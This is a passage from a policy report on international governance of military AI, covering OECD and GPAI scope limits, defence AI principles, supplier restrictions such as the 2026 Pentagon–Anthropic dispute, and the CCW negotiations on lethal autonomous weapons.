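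GPAI's experts have a little more freedom because they can run projects outside the official programme, under a separate brand, after member countries have had three weeks to comment. A study of military AI might be possible this way, but it would get no money from GPAI's budget and would not carry the members' approval.

The OECD Recommendation does not exclude defence, and the OECD lists security among the sectors that use AI, alongside finance, transport and healthcare. Defence is left out because of the organisation's purpose and the people who do its work. The Government of Ireland's *About the OECD* explains that the founding convention commits the organisation to policies that improve economic and social well-being. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, the working party that oversees its AI policy work consists mainly of national officials responsible for AI policy, and its main task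 is to help governments carry out the AI Principles. An expert network advises this working party, and the OECD (2024) describes the network's subject as policy, technical, societal and business topics within the OECD's digital economy work. Members could therefore probably ask for a study of military AI without amending the Recommendation, but they would have to agree to pay for it and send different people.

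### How other texts draw the line

Other civilian AI texts are more explicit than the Recommendation, but their exclusions differ in scope.

| Text | Treatment of defence |
|---|---|
| GPAI terms of reference, 2022 | GPAI "will not work on issues of national defence". |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019, last revised in 2024 | It has neither an exclusion nor any military provisions. |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | It excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". |
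| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, 2025 | Their mandate covers only the non-military domain. |

The AI Act excludes a system only if its purpose is "exclusively" military. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it covers private contractors as well as armies. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act for the civilian ones. If a police force later takes over a system that an army developed, the Act applies to the police.

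The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 according to PACE, excludes defence as a subject, regardless of who does the work. Its drafters had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 Statute excludes defence in almost the same words. The convention is stricter about national security. Governments do not have to apply it when protecting their national security interests, but their activities must still be consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions. The defence clause has no such conditions, although humanitarian law and human rights treaties still bind armed forces independently of the convention.

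The UN General Assembly deals with civilian and military AI in separate resolutions. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists one from 2024 on AI for sustainable development and another on AI in the military domain. The scientific panel, which assesses research on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI governance, both belong to the civilian side. The panel could presumably report that vision models fail in unfamiliar conditions, but assessing what those failures mean for a weapon would exceed its mandate.

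### Why negotiators leave defence out

Some organisations lack the legal power to regulate defence. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the preamble to the AI Act adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The OECD has no such bar, but it has left out arms before. Its long-standing Arrangement on export credits, which limits government subsidies for exporters' loans, does not cover military equipment.

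The ministries that attend are also not responsible for defence. Singapore's minister for digital development and South Korea's science minister chaired the GPAI meeting in February 2026, and India's electronics ministry hosted it. A digital minister can promise to fund a database, but has no authority over which weapons the army buys. Defence ministries could send officials too, but they may prefer a forum where they already control their country's position.

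Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. The OECD's expert groups meet mainly by video call and exchange documents on platforms such as Microsoft Teams. Business groups and trade unions nominate some of the members, and OECD staff may publish summaries of their discussions. These arrangements suit a debate about chatbots or self-driving cars, but an officer could not use them to share the error rate of a classified targeting system. Without such figures, the group would have to rely on press reports, much as the OECD's incident monitor does now.

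Negotiators may also fear that including defence would prevent a civilian agreement. A government that wants complete freedom for its army might accept rules on hiring software and medical devices, but reject the whole text if it also covered missiles. This explanation is plausible but hard to document, because governments seldom admit that they would have refused to sign. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, observe more generally that discussions split by topic, reflecting the political limits and priorities of the forums that host them.

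### The same model under two sets of rules

Because the AI Act excludes military uses, live facial recognition is subject to stricter AI rules when police use it than when an army uses it to kill. The Act prohibits police from using it in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. The Act does not apply if an army puts the same model in a drone to search a street for a person to kill, and uses that version only for military purposes. The army still has to obey humanitarian law, but that law has no equivalent of the Act's detailed requirements for testing and record-keeping.

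The split also leaves a gap in governance when civilian technology is adapted for military use. Boulanin and colleagues write that diplomats negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, largely avoided discussing how civilian advances could become weapons, because military AI was outside the Compact's scope. The talks under the CCW have concentrated on AI already in the military domain. If a drone maker adapted a freely available vision model for targeting, neither process might address it until the drone existed, and by then it would be too late to withdraw the model.

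A civilian body could narrow this gap without regulating weapons, for example by asking developers to assess, before they release a model, how easily others could turn it into part of a weapon. However, small and medium-sized companies commonly told Boulanin and colleagues in consultations that such dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Large AI companies had more resources for this work but were inconsistent in how they did it.

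### Similar principles in defence ministries

Civilian AI principles have military counterparts. In *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Anand and Deng (2023) looked for AI principles in 193 states and found them in 26. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had principles written specifically for defence, while the other 24 had general principles that did not exclude it. They left Russia out of the comparison because its code of ethics ruled out military application. France, Australia and Canada had other guidance on military AI, such as road maps and ways of assessing ethical risk.

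Nineteen of the 26 sets of principles called for human oversight, judgement or control, and 20 called for safety. Most of the principles are general, and the study notes that some may not apply to defence or may apply differently, so the first count is not a count of armies that have promised to keep humans in control of their weapons. Nine states, for example, had a principle against developing AI to harm or deceive people, which no army could apply literally to a missile. Only two had a principle of redundancy, meaning that users should not rely too much on AI and should be able to carry on if it fails. This is a serious omission for armed forces because people easily come to trust a machine's suggestions.

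The search relied on public documents, so it probably missed some texts, and it is now more than three years old, so it does not cover later ones. It counted Singapore's civilian framework but left out the four preliminary principles for military AI that Singapore's defence ministry had announced in 2021. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares them with the American, British and NATO principles, among others. The table below sets three of those military texts beside the closest ideas in the OECD Recommendation.

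| OECD idea | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Fairness | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Transparency and traceability | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Robustness, security and safety | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
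| Ability to override a system (added in 2024) | Governable | Governability | No separate principle |

The overlap is striking, but it more likely arose because the OECD and the Pentagon drew on the same engineers and ethicists, who had discussed these ideas for years, than because defence ministries copied the OECD. The OECD published its Principles first, in May 2019, but similar wording is weak evidence of influence, as the last row shows. The Pentagon's principle of governability, under which people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, came four years before the OECD added its own clause on overriding AI. If similar wording proved influence, the OECD would have copied that idea from the Pentagon, yet the OECD describes the clause as a response to safety concerns and does not mention the Pentagon. Settling the matter would require evidence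 beyond the texts themselves, such as drafting records or interviews with the drafters.

There is better evidence of civilian influence on one British principle, "human-centricity". Liivoja traces it to general debates about AI governance and gives a 2019 Japanese government document as an example. The British military version is narrower than Japan's, but a Ministry of Defence directive still requires staff to identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of military action, and to assess the impact on each group. Liivoja points out that this goes beyond humanitarian law because it also covers problems such as automation bias and the loss of military skills, even when they don't lead to an unlawful attack.

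Governability also adds to what the law requires. Liivoja gives the example of an AI system that tends to cause friendly-fire incidents. The system could be lawful, because no rule of humanitarian law protects soldiers from their own side's mistakes, but an army that took governability seriously would have to be able to switch it off.

The principles are much weaker on how closely people must supervise a weapon. The American and NATO texts refer only to "appropriate levels" of judgement and care. Liivoja doubts that such phrases clarify the law, but suggests that a more precise statement may be impossible for all AI systems, because the control an army needs depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That is a fair defence of vague principles, but their vagueness means that two rivals could both adopt them, field very different weapons, and each believe the other was cheating. None of the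 principles is legally binding.

### Borrowed definitions

The OECD's definition of an AI system could reach military texts more easily than its principles, because a definition does not commit an army to anything. In a note on its digital policy work, the OECD (2024) lists the use of its definition in national and regional legislation among its direct effects on policy. Anand and Deng, who write about defence, also refer readers to the OECD for the meaning of "AI systems".

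That is still a citation by researchers, and at least one important military text uses its own wording. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and roughly 60 states have endorsed, describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. It describes autonomy as operating without further human intervention after activation, which is closer to the definitions of an autonomous weapon than to anything in the OECD's text.

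A shared definition would have some practical value. A company that supplies both hospitals and armies could keep one inventory of its AI systems, and governments could compare how many AI systems each army uses.

### Responsible business rules for suppliers

OECD standards can reach the military more directly through companies, because arms suppliers are businesses. The OECD Recommendation calls on AI actors to adopt responsible business conduct and to cooperate with their suppliers and users. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which date from 1976, set the standards for such conduct. They call for due diligence, which means that companies should check whether their operations, products or business partners harm people, and deal with any harm they find. The 2023 revision makes clear that due diligence extends to the sale and use of technology. The Guidelines do not exempt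 the arms industry, and their commentary states that companies should respect humanitarian law in armed conflicts.

Companies have no legal duty to follow the Guidelines, but the roughly 50 governments that adhere to them must each run an office, called a National Contact Point, that handles complaints. Anyone with a legitimate interest can file one. The office decides whether the complaint deserves further examination and offers mediation. If mediation fails, the office publishes a statement, which in some countries includes a finding on whether the company followed the Guidelines. The office cannot fine the company or award compensation.

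There seems to be no decided case about AI in targeting. The nearest precedent concerns surveillance software. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. The contact point could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but in its final statement in 2015 it criticised the company for failing to carry out proper due diligence and for having no human rights policy.

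A complaint about targeting software could follow the same path. Suppose a company sold an army a system for ranking targets and never asked how much time reviewers would have to check each one. A contact point could criticise the company for not asking, even without proof that the software had contributed to a particular strike. That would avoid the evidence problem that has made Minab so hard to resolve.

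But the contact point belongs to a government, often the one that bought the software. The contact point cannot force the company to hand over a classified contract, and officials in a trade or foreign ministry may hesitate to criticise a supplier their defence ministry depends on. A complaint would have a better chance if the buyer were a foreign army, as in the Gamma case.

### When a supplier sets its own limits

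A company can also restrict military use in its contracts. The best-known test of such restrictions came in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that the AI company Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement. He argued that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using it that way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He also accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

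Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. After Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a step meant to keep its products out of defence contractors' military work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

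Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed less about the weapons themselves than about who should set the limits. The Pentagon's argument has some force, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a company answers mainly to its owners. An army also cannot plan around software whose supplier might refuse a use during a war. But "lawful" is a weak limit, because no treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons and states disagree about how much human control the law already requires. The developer may also know more than its customer about how its model fails, which is a good reason for it to refuse uses it considers unsafe.

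Competition weakens any limit that only one supplier imposes. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days. It accepted lawful use as the general standard. The terms it published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit would change if the policy did. Companies can also drop limits without pressure from a customer's contract. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025.

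Even if every American supplier adopted a limit, two problems would remain. A rival state could not rely on it, because it could not see the contracts or stop the parties from amending them. And a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover decision support. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the risks of civilian AI are a collective action problem, in which companies need governments to set common minimum standards. That conclusion seems to apply at least as strongly to companies that supply armies.

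### Whether the OECD should take up defence

The OECD has skills that the talks on autonomous weapons could use. It has already persuaded governments with different legal systems to accept one definition of AI, and its staff know how to collect comparable data from national administrations. In its note on digital policy, the OECD argues that evidence-based analysis can help defuse politically fraught issues. This experience might help the diplomats in the weapons talks, who have argued for years over whether to include the word "identify" in a definition.

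GPAI's members also include five of the nine countries on Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of military systems (the United States, Israel, Turkey, Estonia and India), according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Agreement among those five would affect a large share of the weapons on the market.

The other four are China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine. If China and Russia stayed out of an OECD agreement, the United States would be limiting itself while its main rivals did not, which American officials have strong reason to avoid. China is one of the OECD's five "Key Partners", large economies that take part in some of its work, but that does not mean it would accept OECD rules on weapons. New GPAI members need the consent of all existing members, so neither China nor Russia could join quickly even if it wanted to.

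The OECD also has no experience of disarmament, and it usually relies on governments' own reports, which requires a degree of openness that armies do not have. Moving discussion of autonomous weapons there would give states that dislike the Geneva talks another excuse to delay them. It could also harm the OECD's civilian work. China and Russia endorsed, through the G20, AI principles based on the OECD's, and they might be less willing to do so again if they saw the OECD as a forum where their rivals coordinated military policy.

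The case against negotiating weapons rules at the OECD is therefore much stronger than the case for it. But the OECD could do useful technical work without such negotiations and without governments revealing anything about their weapons. It could develop methods for testing whether people really check an AI system's suggestions, which matters as much in hospitals as in military targeting. It could also revise its definition of a serious AI incident to distinguish deaths of civilians from deaths of soldiers in lawful attacks.

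## What a treaty on autonomous weapons would prohibit and require

Governments have agreed on much of what a treaty might contain, but not on whether to have one. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report that defines lethal autonomous weapon systems and sets out rules for them, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report creates no legal duties, and the group left its future work for the CCW's review conference to decide in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report leaves out some of the progress made in the talks but is enough to start negotiating from.

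The ICRC took a similar view of the July draft that states brought to the final session. In August, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it urged states to keep the draft's rules and add two more. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

### Two tiers of rules

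Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The ICRC (2026), in a paper written to win support for new rules, stresses that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. A total ban would include the guns that protect ships from missiles. Restrictions alone would let an army argue that any weapon is acceptable if its users are careful enough.

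The experts' text and the ICRC's proposal differ mainly in their criteria for banning a weapon. The experts' text would ban weapons that an army could not use in line with existing humanitarian law. The ICRC would ban those too, but would also ban weapons because of what they target, even if they could conceivably be used lawfully.

### Which weapons the definition covers

In June 2026 the draft definition covered a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it. The law professor Aurel Sari discusses this wording in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Because of the "and", a weapon has to do all three by itself to be covered, so an army could argue that its weapon falls outside the definition if an officer did a small part of the identifying.

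An early version avoided this problem by using only "select and engage", which the campaign group Article 36 welcomed in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). The experts dropped "identify" again in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari wants the word removed because people and machines share the work of identification even in a fully autonomous weapon. Engineers write the target profile and decide how close a match must be, and the weapon applies both. He would treat identification as part of selection.

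On the last day of the session, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that states should read the definition as depending on what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Under those proposals, a manufacturer could have easily avoided the definition by describing a weapon that can hunt people as a defensive system.

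The definition excludes weapons that attack only a target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have already chosen. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes a similar category in American policy, "semi-autonomous" weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier in the week, Ireland called the exception a loophole and said that Brazil and Pakistan shared its concern. The operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer a weapon flies. For example, a military convoy might have picked up refugees by the time the weapon reaches it.

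Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that people would have to choose every member of the group. In den Bosch kept the other word order but recorded that the phrase means a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category, such as tanks, is still autonomous. His explanation addresses Bangladesh's concern more directly than Ireland's, because it does not mention time.

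### The word "lethal"

The group's mandate covers "lethal" autonomous weapon systems, and states disagreed about whether the definition should require lethality. Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from attack. South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to satisfy delegations that wanted the word to have some effect. New Zealand warned that this could make the definition too narrow.

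The dispute matters for weapons that usually destroy equipment. If a weapon had to kill someone to count as lethal, the rules would not cover a drone that blew up an unstaffed radar. The group compromised by keeping the word "lethal" but specifying that a weapon can be covered even when a particular use of it kills nobody. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability supports the same reading. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a weapon that could only injure people.

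### What the group would prohibit

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot be used in line with humanitarian law. It would also prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and it would restate the existing ban on attacking civilians.

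These bans add little to existing law, and some governments accepted them for that reason. Turkey recorded its understanding that every "must" in the September text reflects a duty that a state already has. The rule on anticipating effects could still be useful, because it gives commanders a clear reason not to launch a weapon when they cannot predict what it will hit.

The December draft also included a paragraph directing states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch deleted it during the final week. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. The gap is serious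 for weapons that spread easily, because rules on use apply only after a buyer has the weapon.

The ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. In August the ICRC asked states to keep the rule on anticipating effects and the July draft's requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It proposed no new wording for the ban.

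### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC's proposed ban covers any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines defines those mines in nearly the same words. The July draft had no such ban, and In den Bosch did not mention one when he presented the final elements to diplomats a week after the session.

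The ICRC doubts that armies could use these weapons lawfully. It also worries that police forces would use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It fears that armed groups would acquire or modify them, as has happened with other weapons.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts that the duty to tell civilians from combatants limits where and when armies may use autonomous weapons, but argues that this duty cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This is a fair objection if civilians are the only concern, since some front lines have no civilians. But soldiers surrender and get wounded on every front line, and a weapon that recognises a uniform may not recognise that the soldier wearing it has surrendered or been wounded. The ICRC's case is therefore stronger when it rests on protecting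 these soldiers.

### Human control and human judgement

The September report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, as In den Bosch told diplomats (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). It does not specify how much of either is enough. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) presents as the basis of accountability, while the United States prefers "appropriate levels" of human judgement.

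Requiring "meaningful" control implies a minimum that applies everywhere, whereas requiring "appropriate" judgement lets the standard vary with the situation, so an army can decide that very little judgement is appropriate. For example, a commander might launch a drone to hunt tanks in an empty desert, knowing that it will soon lose radio contact. If she judged the target, the area and the risk to civilians before launch, she could well have exercised "appropriate" judgement. It is less clear that she has "meaningful" control, because she can't stop the drone if a column of refugees appears.

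The December draft combined the ideas of human judgement and human control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Turkey has since stated for the record that the final wording does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to decide what forms of control to use.

Requiring people to assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon, as the ICRC wants, also raises a legal problem. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object the weapon will hit. Someone can know in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that the shape a sensor later detects is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. If a person had to make every legal determination before activation, and nobody can check the particular object until afterwards, no weapon that picks its own targets could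 be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could return the decision to a person, which would make it slower. It could make the legal assessment itself, but current systems cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Or it could abandon an attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, but it would then be considerably less useful.

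His argument exposes a weakness in the ICRC's reasoning, but the weakness matters less if the rules are strict. A person can predict the result much better when a missile is searching for a warship in open sea than when a drone is searching for lorries in a town. This is why the ICRC combines assessment before launch with narrow limits on what the weapon may attack and where.

### Limits on targets, time, area and scale

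The December draft recommended that armies limit the types of targets, the duration of an operation, its geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. It gave no figures. An invented example shows how much the figures matter. A drone looks for military lorries and sees 20 civilian lorries an hour for every square kilometre it searches. It mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a target. If no real target appears first, the chance that it attacks a civilian lorry is:

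10 square kilometres for 6 hours: 1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

2 square kilometres for 1 hour: 1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 4%

Both missions are limited in time and area, so both armies could say they followed the draft. A limit on the number of attacks would help in a different way, by stopping a weapon that has made one mistake from repeating it.

The ICRC's restriction to targets that are military by nature addresses the error rate itself. A tank remains a military objective wherever it goes, whereas a house or a bus becomes one only through its use, location or intended purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The December draft had a looser restriction, to "military objects", which the July draft dropped. Armies would lose a useful option under the ICRC's rule, since they could not send an autonomous weapon against a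 farmhouse that the enemy was firing from.

The December draft includes two other measures on what happens after launch. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for example by learning during the attack. An army should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody can deactivate after launch, as long as it has such a mechanism, for example a timer.

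### Testing, training and accountability

The December draft recommended testing in realistic simulations, training for commanders and operators, and new reviews after changes that significantly affect targeting. It also recommended measures against biased data and automation bias. Most of these were worded as things states "should" do. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argued that they should become legal requirements.

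States disagreed about "explainable" and similar terms, which some delegations said had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. In den Bosch kept the terms in his revised draft and tried to clarify them. He also replaced the requirement that people understand a weapon with a requirement that it can be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The new requirement is much weaker, because an army could meet it with a good manual even if nobody in the army understood the weapon.

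The draft stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine and that every weapon needs a responsible chain of command. It required states to have internal procedures for investigating possible violations, so armies would still investigate their own strikes.

| Element | Agreed in September 2026 | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | It depends on what a weapon can do without human intervention. | The word "identify"; weapons that attack a group chosen in advance |
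| Prohibitions | Existing humanitarian law applies in full. | Bans on targeting people, and on making or transferring some weapons |
| Human role | The law requires control and human judgement. | How much, at what moment, and who decides |
| Limits on use | States need measures to exercise control. | Restriction to targets that are military by nature |
| Testing and training | People must be able to understand a weapon's use and effects. | The meaning of "explainable"; whether the measures are duties |
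| Accountability | Responsibility stays with people. | Whether the rules add to existing duties |

### Three weapons under both texts

| Weapon | Experts' text | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Permitted with restrictions | Permitted with restrictions |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Permitted with restrictions; no clear limit on time or area | Permitted against military radars only; still no clear limit on time or area |
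| Drone that attacks people by appearance or behaviour | No specific ban; illegal in most places, unclear in some | Banned |

The Phalanx, a ship's gun, falls within the definition even though its purpose is defensive. It is still easy to permit under both texts because its targets, missiles, are military by nature, it covers a small area, and a sailor can switch it off. It might not be permitted near a busy air route, where the crew would have to be able to anticipate what the gun would do if an airliner came close. The December draft also left room to exclude some types of system later, and ship defences would be an obvious candidate.

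The Harpy, a munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, can fly into an area without prior information about where its targets are. Sari writes that it circles, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile air-defence systems, dives on a match, and aborts if the signal stops. It counts as autonomous because it selects its own target from a category. The ICRC lists military radars as military by nature, so its rule on targets would allow the Harpy.

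Neither text is clear about the surroundings of the Harpy's target. A radar can be a lawful target and still stand beside a block of flats, and the Harpy's library of signals contains no information about what is nearby. An army could meet the requirement by searching only areas it knows to be empty, but the draft does not specify how sure it has to be. It is also unclear how to classify a Harpy launched at one known radar. The exception for targets chosen in advance would seem to apply, but the weapon can still choose another target.

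Such a weapon is harder to assess when it identifies targets with a camera. Sari's other example, Rafael's SPICE-250, learns the appearance of different types of target and compares it with the camera's images. A military radar signal is fairly direct evidence of a military radar, but the shape of a lorry is much weaker evidence of who is using it.

Suppose a drone attacks anyone who carries a rifle or moves like a soldier. In a city, it would mistake police officers and armed guards for fighters, and the experts' text would prohibit its use because nobody could limit its effects as the law requires. It is less clear whether the text would prohibit its use on a remote front line with no civilians. An army could cite the text and show in tests that the drone almost always hits enemy soldiers, while another government could cite the same text and object that the drone cannot recognise surrender.

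The ICRC's ban would settle the matter in both places, but it has its own grey area. A drone that homes in on tanks attacks an object, even though it will probably kill the crew. A drone that follows a particular person's phone would very likely be illegal, because the phone is a proxy for its owner. A drone that attacks motorcycles is harder to classify, since a moving motorcycle always has a rider.

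### Decision-support software

Software such as Maven would mostly fall outside both texts, because a person approves the attack. A system that launches a drone unless an officer objects within 30 seconds meets the definition, because it can attack without human intervention, but one that waits for the officer to press a button does not, even if she presses it after two seconds. Sari's broad reading of "select" might cover the worst cases, where approval is a token click, on the grounds that the machine makes the real selection, but states have not agreed to that reading.

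The best reason to include decision support is that most of the documented civilian harm from AI in targeting involves it. Leaving it out would also give armies a reason to keep a nominal human step, since they could avoid every limit on time, area and targets by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon. The button would do little to protect people in the target area.

But decision support is a very broad category that could include a database, a map or a program that marks vehicles on a satellite image, and some of these tools help officers notice civilians. The person who approves a strike already has a legal duty to verify the target. Adding decision support would also reopen debate over the scope of a text that took three years to agree, and might lose the support of states that accepted it only because it was narrow.

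The central rules would not fit decision support well either. Requiring a person to choose the target does not prevent software from misleading her into a bad choice. Decision support needs other rules, such as ones that guarantee enough time for each review, a record of what the reviewer saw and access to evidence the software did not select. These would work better in a separate agreement. States could begin with the December draft's measures on automation bias, realistic testing and understandable interfaces, which would apply to targeting software with hardly any rewriting.

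## How the consensus rule shapes the Geneva talks

Any party to the CCW can block a decision, so governments could agree on everything a treaty should prohibit and still fail to adopt one. In November 2026, most parties wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, but after a week of talks the parties agreed on a mandate that does not include the word "negotiate".

### From draft to protocol

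At their annual meetings and five-yearly Review Conferences, the CCW's parties can give the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate, which sets the group's task and deadline. The group discusses its chair's drafts, adopts a report and sends it to the parties, who decide what to do with it. If they adopt a protocol, it enters into force six months after 20 states have formally accepted it.

Under the consensus rule, the chair asks whether any state objects to a decision, and it passes if none does. A state that dislikes a text can therefore let it through by staying silent. But until the parties have adopted a protocol, one objection is enough to stop the process at any step.

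| Step | What needs consensus | Effect of one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a meeting | Agenda and rules of procedure | Formal sessions cannot go ahead as planned. |
| Giving a mandate | The group's task and deadline | The parties have to weaken the mandate or go without one. |
| Reporting back | The group's text and recommendations | The disputed passage, or the whole report, fails. |
| Adopting a protocol | The final wording | There is no protocol. |
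| Joining a protocol | Nothing, since each state decides for itself | The objector stays out and the others go ahead. |

If a mandate is blocked, a majority of the parties to the Convention can have the UN Secretary-General convene a special conference on a new protocol. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way that states adopted the Convention in 1980, which was by consensus. An objecting state could therefore still block the protocol, though it could no longer prevent the negotiations.

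### The path to the 2026 text

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They set up the Group of Governmental Experts at the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, and the group first met in November 2017.

In 2019 the group completed eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. States should check whether a new weapon is lawful, assess its risks, and protect it against hacking and against theft by terrorists. They should not describe the technology as if it were human, or hold back peaceful uses of it. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject and seeks to balance military necessity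 and humanitarian concerns.

None of the eleven principles prohibits a weapon or sets a minimum level of human control, which helps explain why nobody objected. Later drafts still used them as a starting point. The September 2026 report, for example, repeats the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

The mandate behind that report dates from November 2023, when the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (wording from Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as the outline of a protocol, and the United States could treat them as voluntary guidelines in outline. This ambiguity allowed the work to begin but left the main disagreement unresolved.

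By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The parties' annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, explained that his nomination depended on a shortened format, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate but set the dates for the group's 2026 sessions and the Seventh Review Conference.

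### Rival proposals for the next mandate

The Review Conference had to decide what the group would do next, and governments arrived with incompatible proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would produce a draft protocol. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements during the negotiations rather than discuss them again beforehand, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

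Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable in October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the timetable allowed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 to negotiate a draft protocol.

The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text. It argued that governments could revise such a text more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Britain, France and Germany took a middle position and were willing to negotiate a text without deciding its legal form in advance.

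| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal form | 2028 | 20 |

Leaving the legal form open makes the drafting easier to start, because a government can help draft a text without accepting that it will be binding. But it also makes the drafting harder, because diplomats who don't know whether they are writing a treaty are likely to keep arguing over "shall" and "should", as they did at the experts' final session.

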